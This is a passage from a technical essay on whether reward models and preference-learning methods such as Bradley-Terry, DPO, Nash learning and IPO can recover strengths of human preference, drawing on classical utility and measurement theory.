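Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. Their result matters to developers who use language models as annotators, since they may be fitting one set of scores to choices that no single set could have produced. It doesn't show that human annotators behave this way.

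### Responses that always win

If annotators choose A over B every time, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss. A gap of 5 gives an average loss of 0.007 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005, so no finite gap minimizes it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a best set of scores is guaranteed to exist if every response wins at least once against every other.

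Ana's and Ben's unvarying choices don't meet this condition. If a developer gave A, B and C separate scores and fitted them to either person's clicks, the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training continued. The final gaps would depend on when the developer stopped and on any limits placed on the scores.

When annotators judge each pair only once, the winner of every pair has a perfect record. The gaps between scores stay moderate because the network has to score similar responses similarly, and annotators sometimes choose the franker answer and sometimes the gentler one. Where annotators would all agree, the gaps lack this limit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally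 large. Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, which avoids extremely large gaps but leaves out the cases where the most may be at stake.

### What the scores leave open

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons doesn't determine the level of the scores, just as 10, 9 and 1 described Ana's graded preferences no better than 110, 109 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The best language model to train against those scores also stays the same, because it only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given. Some developers remove the ambiguity by setting the average score for each prompt to zero.

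The zero point therefore has no meaning. A positive score doesn't show that annotators wanted the response, and a negative one doesn't show that they disliked it. We also can't compare scores across prompts. If the frank answer scores 2.1 and a recipe for onion soup scores 5, that doesn't show people thought better of the recipe, since we could add 10 to the score of every answer about the father and fit the annotators' choices equally well. We can still compare gaps between answers to the same prompt. If one soup recipe beats another by 3 and the frank answer beats the gentle one by 1.1, the first gap is larger whatever constant we add to each prompt's scores. So if annotators have graded desires, the reward model can at best recover the differences between them.

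Developers could fix the levels for different prompts relative to one another by asking annotators to compare responses across prompts. Only one arbitrary constant would then remain for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes about which is better. Their experiments supported this, but they simulated the annotators with an existing reward model, which can compare any two responses because it assigns each a number. It is less clear what a person would mean by preferring an answer about an elderly father to a soup recipe.

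The unit of the scale is also arbitrary. Gölz and colleagues multiply the difference in utility by an extra factor, beta, which is higher when there is less noise. A utility difference of 0.5 with a beta of 2.2 predicts the same choices as a difference of 0.1 with a beta of 11, because both products are 1.1. The usual reward model has no separate beta. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the standard formula from a more general one by fixing the spread of the noise, which in effect makes noise the unit of measurement. A reward gap of 1.1 could therefore reflect a small difference that annotators notice reliably or a large one that they judge erratically.

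### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the developer fits the language model directly to the comparisons. This method still relies on the assumption that each response has a score.

The method begins with the last step of ordinary RLHF. Let k be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version. Mathematicians can write down the ideal result of this training:

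π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/k) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, and π(y) is the probability that the trained model does. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rearranging gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = k log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + k log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z cancels in that difference. The developer can therefore put the remaining terms directly into the usual loss and adjust the language model until the loss is small.

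For example, let k be 1, and suppose training has doubled the probability of the frank answer and halved the probability of the gentle one. Their scores, leaving out the part they share, are 0.69 and −0.69. The gap of 1.39 corresponds to odds of four to one, so this language model implicitly predicts that annotators will choose the frank answer 80% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any set of Bradley-Terry scores can take this form if we ignore the constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore make the same predictions as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and it rules out the same patterns, including cycles. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked about as well as reinforcement learning or better. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning.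 Some other methods don't give each response a score, but DPO still does, using the language model itself instead of a separate reward model.

### Three ways to read a score

In 2026, Pukdee and colleagues still described Bradley-Terry as the predominant approach. Its formula uses one number per response, which a developer can interpret as the strength of a desire, a summary of preferences or a tool for prediction.

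The usual presentation encourages the first of these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that each item has a "latent strength", which people's observed preferences reflect imperfectly. The fixed true utilities that Sun and colleagues assume play a similar role. If this hidden quantity is how much an annotator wants the response, then the reward model estimates graded desires, up to an unknown constant. But neither derivation requires the quantity to be a desire, just as a team's ability is not something the referee wants. It might equally be the quality of the response, which annotators perceive with some error.

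A developer who reads the scores as a summary of the choices makes no claim about where those choices come from. Three scores can summarize the figures of 75%, 75% and 90%, much as a utility function in Ramsey's tradition represents a pattern of preferences between gambles. The summary is accurate only if the gaps between the scores add up. A person with consistent graded preferences could meet this condition without having an attitude to any response on its own.

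The predictive reading assumes even less. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and an approximation can be useful even where the gaps between scores don't quite add up. Pukdee and colleagues show how little psychology the scores require. One machine could supply the chosen responses while another, working independently, supplies the rejected ones. If the first produces the frank answer 60% of the time and the gentle one 40%, and the second produces them 20% and 80% of the time, then the probability that a record has the frank answer chosen and the gentle one rejected is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Among records that contain both answers, the frank one is therefore chosen six times out of seven.

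These records fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, although nobody compared any answers. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as chosen and how often it appears as rejected. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever choices fit the model, some process of this kind would generate the same choice probabilities. They also warn that the model may fit badly if the developer made each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent.

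Fitting a reward model therefore doesn't presuppose graded desires. Reading the scores as strengths of desire requires further assumptions, which can't be checked by fitting the model. One is that annotators' choices reflect what they want rather than what the guidelines favour. Another is that the strength of a desire for one option doesn't depend on which option it is compared with.

### When the order of the scores is enough

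For some purposes, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference. Sun and colleagues give the example of best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The system selects the same response whether the scores are 10, 9 and 1 or 3, 2 and 1.

The Bradley-Terry formula may be optional. Sun and colleagues tried ignoring the pairing and training an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using simulated annotators who made mistakes at different rates. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

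Knowing the order of responses isn't enough when training depends on average scores, as in the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. Suppose the penalty keeps a language model from always writing A, and it can either write B every time or write A and C equally often. With Ana's values, writing B is better, for the same reason that the concertgoer preferred the dinner to the coin toss. With Ben's values of 10, 2 and 1, mixing A and C is better, because it averages 5.5 while B scores 2. The same problem arises across prompts. If a change to the model improves its answers to medical questions but makes its soup recipes worse, you can't tell from a list of which response won on each prompt whether the gain outweighs the loss.

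The gaps between scores also affect how fast the language model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the language model is likely to write, and low scores only to gibberish the language model would never produce. The language model then gets almost no signal about which of its usual responses to favour. The proof concerns a simplified language model, but experiments on real ones with up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

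However, the gaps between scores that make training fast need not be the true gaps. In some of those experiments, Razin and colleagues could train the language model on the reward they were trying to increase, but it improved more when they trained it on a different reward model that spread its scores more widely.

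## When choices determine strength as well as order

To check whether a reward model has the true gaps between responses, we need a way to find those gaps. In the 1940s and 1950s, mathematicians, economists and philosophers worked out what kinds of answers from a person would reveal them. Their results usually include a representation theorem, which gives conditions under which a set of numbers matches everything the person chooses or judges, and a uniqueness theorem, which states how far we can change those numbers and still have them match.

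| What the person does | Main condition | What her answers determine |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between options she would get for certain | Her choices form a ranking without cycles | Order only |
| Chooses between lotteries | Her ranking of lotteries survives mixing them with a common alternative | Relative sizes of the gaps |
| Judges which of two differences is larger | Her judgements fit together, and there are many options | Relative sizes of the gaps |
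| Chooses repeatedly from the same pairs | Larger differences produce more frequent choices, and there are many options | Relative sizes of the gaps |

Even when the answers determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers, the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Whether the numbers also measure strengths of desire depends on the kind of data.

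### From sure choices to lotteries

Choices between sure outcomes, the kind that annotators make, do the least to determine strength of desire. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves gives the analogy of a team that has to carry cubic packages through doorways. The team can easily say which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume. Packages with widths of 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced by width, but their volumes are 1, 8 and 27, which puts the middle package much closer to the smallest. Someone who knew only the ranking couldn't choose between these scales.

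Choices between lotteries reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another, as well as how they rank them. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer response A to B and B to C, so they give the same answers in ordinary comparisons. A is worth 10 and C is worth 1 to both of them, but B is worth 9 to Ana and only 2 to Ben. Each can either have B for certain or toss a coin that gives them A on heads and C on tails. The toss is worth 5.5 on average, so Ana takes B and Ben tosses the coin.

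We can also measure how far apart they are by varying the odds. Ana should be indifferent between B and the lottery when her chance of getting A is 8/9, or about 89%, since 8/9 × 10 + 1/9 × 1 = 9. Ben should be indifferent when his chance is 1/9, or about 11%. If we set C at 0 and A at 1 for each of them, the value of B is 8/9 for Ana and 1/9 for Ben.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for any number of options if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions. She must rank all the lotteries consistently. Her preferences must also be continuous, so that she reaches a point of indifference as the odds improve. The most contested condition is independence. If Ana is indifferent between B and the 89% lottery, she must also be indifferent between a coin toss for B or some third thing and a coin toss for the lottery or that same third thing.

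When someone meets these conditions, we can give each option a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. We can replace Ana's 10, 9 and 1 with 110, 109 and 101, or with 1, 0.89 and 0, but not with Ben's 10, 2 and 1. Three options are enough to get an exact answer because we can vary the odds as finely as we like.

The odds have to be the ones the person believes in. In an experiment with 17 students, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak used dice with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three (*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, 1958). They checked that a student didn't mind which syllable brought the larger prize, but did respond when a prize changed by a cent. Without such checks, someone who thinks the dice favour one syllable could seem to value the prizes differently from how she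 does.

### Attitudes to risk

Ana may have taken B because she dislikes gambling. Suppose she and Ben both want A, B and C with strengths of 10, 5.5 and 1, which puts B exactly halfway between the other two, but Ana is cautious and Ben enjoys risk. They could still make all the choices I have just described, including Ana's indifference at 89% and Ben's at 11%, and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Ana's value of 9 for B would then combine a desire of strength 5.5 with her caution, and Ben's value of 2 would combine the same desire with his taste for risk.

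Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that Leonard Savage, who developed the theory further, warned in 1954 against confusing lottery-based utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. That same year, Daniel Ellsberg published an article distinguishing the classic notion of "measurable utility" from the then-current one.

The best-known dispute began with John Harsanyi, who in 1955 considered a society in which each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. He proved that if society's preferences also meet them, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's lottery-based utilities. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent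 measure of welfare, and so hadn't shown that welfare was what society should add up. The dispute was about welfare, but the same objection applies to anyone who reads lottery-based utilities as strengths of desire.

John Weymark argued in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* that a person's preferences between lotteries are themselves only a ranking, and that we represent them with averages because it is convenient. If we square all of Ana's numbers, A, B and C become 100, 81 and 1, and the coin toss becomes 5.5², or 30.25. All her lotteries stay in the same order, but the toss is no longer the average of its prizes, which would be 50.5. The gap between B and C also shrinks from eight times the gap between A and B to about four times.

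Sen said his own numbers for welfare came from introspection. Harsanyi later complained that Sen proposed to use lottery-based utilities for every practical purpose but refused to call them welfare. Greaves largely sides with Harsanyi, arguing that before decision theory the word "well-being" may have had no exact numerical meaning, much as "twice as big" has none for packages. If so, Harsanyi was making a vague word precise, and there was no separate quantity for him to miss.

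She supports this by considering other ways to put well-being on a numerical scale. One could count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, but there might be infinitely many. One could look for a quantity in the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire, but nobody has established that a suitable one exists. One could add up the contributions of health, housing, education and so on if each were independent of the others, but she finds that independence implausible.

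If strength of desire is similarly vague, a developer is free to define it by lotteries. But she won't learn everything she might want to know from that definition. Suppose she wants to know whether Ana would be almost as satisfied with B as with A when no gamble is involved. Ana's caution about coin tosses is irrelevant to that question, but it affects the lottery-based number.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi without using lotteries to define welfare. They imagine an observer who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the total. They suppose that she can extend this ranking to lotteries, that the extended ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that she follows people's own preferences between lotteries whenever nobody disagrees. By Harsanyi's theorem,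 she must then also rank outcomes by a sum of lottery-based utilities, suitably scaled.

The two sums must therefore rank all certain outcomes in the same order. If the observer moves one unit of welfare from Ana to Ben, total welfare stays the same however much each of them had, so the sum of lottery-based utilities must stay the same too. If people's welfare can vary independently, this is possible only if each unit of welfare always adds the same amount of lottery-based utility. Ana's welfare and her lottery-based utility then differ at most in their zero point and unit.

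Someone who thinks Ana is merely cautious can reject Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption that the observer should follow her preferences. Suppose that only Ana is affected, that A, B and C give her 10, 5 and 1 units of welfare, and that she still prefers B to the coin toss. An observer who wanted the highest expected welfare would toss the coin, because the toss has an expected welfare of 5.5 and B gives only 5. Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption rules this out, so their argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the observer should sometimes discount a person's caution. They claim only to have answered Sen's objection, not to have justified utilitarianism.

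### Judging differences directly

We could avoid gambling by asking Ana whether A is better than B by more than B is better than C. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) gave conditions under which judgements like this determine the relative sizes of the gaps, just as choices between lotteries do.

The judgements have to be consistent with each other. If A exceeds B by at least as much as C exceeds D, then A must exceed C by at least as much as B exceeds D, because A − B ≥ C − D is the same inequality as A − C ≥ B − D. Davidson and Marschak call a version of this the quadruple condition. Someone who favours A over B by 1, B over C by 8 and A over C by only 3 doesn't meet it. She favours B over C by more than she favours A over C, so she should rank B above A, but she ranks A above B.

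Choices also determine strength only if there are enough options. With only three, Ana's answer shows that B is in the upper half of the range between A and C. On a scale where A is 10 and C is 1, B could be worth 6 or 9.9. We could narrow this down by finding a response that Ana places exactly halfway between A and C, which would be worth 5.5, then one halfway between that response and A, worth 7.75, and so on. After four such steps, we would know that B is worth between about 8.9 and 9.4. If no response falls at the next midpoint, we can't take the next step.

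These numbers measure graded preferences fairly directly, since Ana was asked how much better one option is than another. They don't show whether she arrived at her answers by comparing two desires. The problem Burdman raised about desires also applies here, because "better by more" could refer to importance, urgency or expected pleasure. Many economists distrust such judgements for a different reason. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that most economists tie preference to choice and think choice reveals only order.

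If we trust the judgements, we can use them to check what lotteries measure. Ana should be indifferent between B and the coin toss exactly when she judges B to be halfway between A and C. If she puts B halfway but firmly refuses to toss the coin, caution is the likely explanation. Mongin had earlier proposed this link between lotteries and differences as an axiom, but he and Fleurbaey came to think that using it to defend Harsanyi begs the question, because it assumes the agreement that Sen doubted. We can still test it as a hypothesis about a particular annotator. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) likewise finds that one attempt by the philosopher John Broome to rescue Harsanyi relies on judgements of strength as well as the usual conditions on lotteries.

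### Choice frequency and importance

Choice frequencies are closer to the data that developers have. They seem to offer cardinal information without requiring anyone to gamble or to introspect about differences. Davidson and Marschak define a utility function, u, by the rule that

P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) if and only if u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D)

Here each P is the probability that one person makes the choice. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Psychologists going back to Gustav Fechner had assumed that if people notice two differences equally often, the differences feel equally large. To apply this to desires, we need the extra premise that if people notice two differences between desires equally often, those differences in strength are equal.

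Psychologists already made an exception for differences that people always notice, and Davidson and Marschak show why it is needed. Everyone would choose six cents over five, and $5,000 over nothing. If equal choice frequencies meant equal differences in value, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They therefore assume that every choice in their theory has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

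This assumption doesn't remove the difficulty. In the examples from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, one answer corrects a spelling mistake and another corrects dangerous medical advice. If annotators occasionally click the wrong button, each corrected answer might win 99% of the time. Both probabilities are then below 1, but they are equal, even though the medical correction matters far more.

A lottery illustrates this. Suppose a user is equally likely to ask the question with the misspelt answer or the question with the dangerous one, and the developer can correct only one answer. If the two corrections were equally valuable, an annotator should be indifferent about which one the developer makes, but hardly anyone would be. Davidson and Marschak state a condition of this kind, which requires a person's choice frequencies to agree with her choices between even-chance lotteries. If it fails,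 choice frequencies and choices between lotteries can't be measuring the same thing.

How often someone chooses the better option depends on how easily she can recognise it. If the medical answer contained a subtle error about dosage, annotators might choose the correct one only 60% of the time, and the formula would then treat the spelling correction as the larger improvement. A difference is especially easy to recognise when the options are otherwise identical. Davidson and Marschak expect people always to choose a bundle that contains more of one good and no less of another, however small the advantage, and an answer with one typo removed is much like such a bundle.

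Another limitation of frequencies is that people may choose too consistently. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered people the same pairs of wagers repeatedly. People almost always repeated their choice, even though the wagers in each pair had equal expected winnings. Davidson and Marschak had reversed the order and inserted other questions in between, but they suspected that people still remembered their earlier choices. So in the main experiment they never offered a person the same pair twice, and tested indirect consequences of the theory instead. Ana and Ben are an extreme case, since their choices never vary.

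### How the noise curve sets the scale

Suppose that a larger gap between two options always means the preferred one is chosen more often. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then the gap between A and B is the larger one. But a developer with only these figures can't tell how many times larger it is without assuming a curve that relates gaps to probabilities.

| Assumed curve | Gap behind a 99% win, relative to a 75% win | Value of B if C is 0 and A is 1 |
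|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| Cauchy | 31.8 | 0.03 |

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, and Thurstone's model uses the normal curve. The straight line and the Cauchy curve, which allows for occasional very large errors, are less common choices, but they fit these two figures equally well.

The difference between the logistic and normal curves is large enough to affect what a developer does. Suppose a change to a language model improves its answer to one question by the gap that implies a 99% win rate, and worsens its answers to four others by the gap that implies a 75% win rate. If all five questions are equally common, the change is worthwhile on the logistic curve, where the first gap is about 4.2 times the second. It does more harm than good on the normal curve, where the ratio is only about 3.4.

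Comparing A with C could in principle show which curve is right. The logistic curve predicts that A will win 99.7% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 99.9%. In a thousand comparisons, C would win about three times on the logistic curve and about once on the normal. A developer would need several thousand comparisons of this pair to tell the curves apart with any confidence, but she typically has only one.

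Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, showed that with rich enough data we don't need to assume a curve. His theorem uses only the order of the probabilities. As Davidson and Marschak present it, the quadruple condition must hold for choice frequencies, and the frequencies must vary continuously. The options must also be varied enough that if, for example, one beats A 90% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, then for every percentage in between, some option beats A exactly that often. Under these conditions, the frequencies determine the relative sizes of all the gaps.

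Suppose a developer finds five responses, each of which beats the next 75% of the time. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps, so the four steps between them are equal whatever the curve. She then compares the first response with the fifth. If the first wins more than 99% of the time, the four steps add up to more than the gap that produces a 99% win rate, and if it wins less often, they add up to less. The normal curve predicts 99.7% and the logistic curve 98.8%, so she can learn from the result which curve is closer to the truth. With smaller steps, such as responses that each beat the next 55% of the time, she could measure any gap more precisely.

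She can't do this with only three responses. Davidson and Marschak work through such a case, in which A beats B more reliably than B beats C. If C is 0 and A is 1, the order of the frequencies allows B to have any value from 0 to 1/2. Every value of B in the table is within that range, and the assumed curve determines which one B gets.

The frequencies also have to come from one person, or from people who are alike in the relevant respects. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, many repeated comparisons would reveal her utilities, apart from the zero point. A single comparison from each of many people would not, because a 75% share for one option may then measure only how many people prefer that option, however strongly or weakly each of them prefers it.

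Even ideal data wouldn't establish that equally frequent choices reflect equally strong desires. An annotator's choice frequencies could satisfy all of Debreu's conditions and yield a precise scale of how reliably she tells responses apart. The spelling correction and the medical correction could still be equal on that scale, even if she cared more about the medical one.

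## Learning methods that need no score for single responses

A reward model can only represent choices that some set of scores could have produced. Other methods start from the probability that one response beats another, and don't require the probabilities for different pairs to be consistent with one another.

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the question about the elderly father: A is frank, B is gentle and C is brief. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three.

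As with the cycle described earlier, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that, in general, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. A wins 2/3 of the time against B and 1/3 of the time against C, so its average is one half. B and C have the same average, so they get the same score as A.

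The scores are equal only if the three answers are equally common in the data. If half of the answers are A and a quarter each are B and C, then C has the highest average win rate, because it is often compared with A, which it usually beats. C's fitted score is about 0.17 above A's, and A's is about 0.17 above B's. A language model trained on these scores without a penalty would always write C, even though B, which has the lowest score, beats C two times in three. If B were the most common answer, A would have the highest score. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the mix of answers whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the choices exactly.

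### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The developer can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, then adjust it to fit human comparisons. The two probabilities for a pair must add up to one, so if A is preferred to B with probability 2/3, B is preferred to A with probability 1/3. But these probabilities don't restrict how likely either response is to be preferred to a third response, C.

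The developer still has to decide how often the language model should write each answer. Munos and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. Each chooses a language model, both models respond to the same prompt, and the preference model gives each player's chance of winning. They look for a language model that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent chooses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. If both players choose it, neither can do better by switching, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

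A model that always writes A loses two times in three to one that always writes C. A model that writes each answer a third of the time wins exactly half the time against any opponent. Against C, for example, A wins 1/3 of the time, B wins 2/3, and C ties with itself, which counts as 1/2. Every other mixture loses to at least one of the three answers. A model must write C at least as often as B to avoid losing to A, A at least as often as C to avoid losing to B, and B at least as often as A to avoid losing to C, so it must write all three equally often.

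To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, and here it applies to both players. At each step, the current model plays against an opponent m, which is a blend of the current model and the starting one. The algorithm works out how often each response y would beat m, and sets

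new probability of y ∝ m(y) × e^(s × P(y beats m))

Here m(y) is the probability that the opponent writes y, and s is the step size.

Suppose the starting model writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 46% and C 54%. One update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 50%, 24% and 26%. As C becomes more common, B starts to do better, and then A does. Algorithms that play only against the latest version of the model may therefore circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD settles, because its opponent is always a mixture of the latest version and the starting model.

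The penalty keeps it from settling at exactly a third each. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the equilibrium in this example is about 42% A, 23% B and 35% C. A weaker penalty would bring the shares closer to equal, but halving it quadruples the number of steps the proof requires to guarantee the same accuracy.

The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every possible response separately, which is impossible for a large language model. In practice, the current model writes one response and the blended opponent writes another. The developer takes the probability that the first response wins and subtracts one half and the penalty. The developer then makes that response more likely if the result is positive or less likely if it is negative.

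Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of forum posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an ordinary RLHF model 60% of the time. A version that played only against itself beat the RLHF model 49% of the time, and one that played only against the starting model did so 15% of the time. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The experiment also didn't test whether the preferences contained cycles, so the advantage could have come from something other than handling cycles.

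Later work has mostly been about how quickly such methods reach the equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one algorithm reaches the equilibrium of the original game without a penalty, provided that some equilibrium uses every response. Our cycle meets this condition, but it would not if we added a fourth answer that lost to all the others. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that simpler versions of Nash learning may try too few unfamiliar responses, and that the resulting harm can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. They propose a version that avoids this by exploring more. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

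### Using win rates as rewards

Some methods drop the Bradley-Terry model but still give each response a number. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a language model to maximise its average probability of beating a fixed opponent, minus the usual penalty.

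When the Bradley-Terry model holds, ordinary RLHF and DPO maximise the average logarithm of the odds of winning. On that scale, going from a 90% to a 99% chance of winning is worth slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Under IPO, the first improvement is worth 9 points and the second 40.

The difference matters most when one answer wins every comparison. The Bradley-Terry gap is then infinite, and the ideal DPO model never writes the losing answer, however strong the penalty. An answer can win every comparison by chance, since one that people prefer 80% of the time will win all of its comparisons about half the time if there are only three. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers don't fit the reward model perfectly.

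IPO avoids it by giving each record a finite target. In the earlier DPO example, training doubled the probability of the frank answer and halved that of the gentle one, producing a gap of 1.39. If the frank answer won every time, DPO would keep widening that gap. The form of the IPO loss in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) implies that, with the same penalty, IPO's target would be a gap of 0.5.

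In our cycle, however, IPO does no better than Bradley-Terry. If the fixed opponent writes the three answers equally often, each has a win rate of one half, and IPO leaves the language model unchanged. If the opponent writes A half the time, IPO favours C. A response's win rate therefore depends on which responses it is compared with and how often, so it can't be the strength of an attitude to that response alone. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the trained model directly from the win probabilities, the starting model and the way the developer samples responses.

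Self-play preference optimisation replaces the fixed opponent with the model being trained. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) have the model produce several responses to the same prompt, then compare every pair and reward each response by the share of the others it beats. These rewards change with the model, so if it begins to write C too often, B wins more of its comparisons and becomes more likely. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the successive models approaches the equilibrium, and that if a single reward function explains the choices, the method finds the best model for that reward.

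The experiments used simulated control tasks rather than language. One test combined artificial groups with different tastes to create cyclic preferences. Training with a reward model always ended with a single fixed behaviour, whereas self-play found the mixture of behaviours.

### Strengths that belong to pairs

In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility that assigns a number φ(A, B) to each pair of options. The number is positive if the person prefers A to B and zero if she is indifferent. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). To compare two lotteries, we average φ over every combination of their prizes. φ is in effect a graded preference that need not come from scores for single options.

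Gölz and colleagues point out that Nash learning without a penalty is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn studied in 1984. The payoff for A against B is A's win margin, the probability that A wins minus the probability that it loses. In our cycle, this is 1/3 for each step. These payoffs are skew-symmetric too, so Nash learning compares language models as Fishburn's theory compares lotteries, but with win margins instead of strengths of preference.

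Fishburn's numbers reduce to differences between scores exactly when they add up along every chain:

φ(A, C) = φ(A, B) + φ(B, C)

If this holds for all options, we can pick any option Z and define u(X) = φ(X, Z). Then φ(X, Y) = φ(X, Z) + φ(Z, Y) = u(X) − u(Y), so we have ordinary expected utility again. Ana's strengths of 1, 8 and 9 meet the condition, but the earlier pattern of 1, 8 and 3 doesn't.

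Singh and Davidov (2024) show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* how to separate the part of a set of comparisons that scores can represent from the part that is purely cyclic. We can apply this to a case where A beats B by 1, B beats C by 8 and A beats C by 3. Each option's score is its average margin against all three options, counting its margin against itself as zero. This gives A a score of 4/3, B 7/3 and C −11/3.

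| Pair | Strength | Difference between scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B over C | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C over A | −3 | −5 | 2 |

The remainder is a cycle of strength 2. B gets the highest score because it beats C by such a wide margin, even though the person prefers A to B. In the cycle of three answers, all the scores are zero and only the cyclic part is left.

A preference model can represent a cycle compactly by giving each response more than one number. For example, A, B and C can each have two coordinates that place them at equal distances around a circle, and the log odds that one beats another can depend on the sine of the angle between them. With a suitable radius, the model predicts that each response beats the next with probability 2/3. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) develops a general preference model that can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets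 Cyclicity* (2026) separates an overall ranking from cyclic differences, by analogy with the board game Stratego, where higher-ranking pieces normally capture lower ones but a few pieces break the order. The paper only hypothesizes that human preferences have this structure.

### What a win probability leaves out

These methods show that a developer can train a language model even if the preference-based view is correct. None of them needs annotators to have attitudes to single responses, and Nash learning doesn't even need their preferences to form a ranking. But the methods don't reveal how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

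Consider Ana and Ben again. Ana values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 1, while Ben values them at 10, 2 and 1. Both always choose A over B and B over C. Suppose, as before, that the language model can't always write A, and must either write B every time or write A and C equally often. B loses to A and beats C, so each policy wins half the time against the other, whether Ana or Ben is choosing. The game therefore treats the policies as tied, although Ana would do much better with B and Ben with the mixture.

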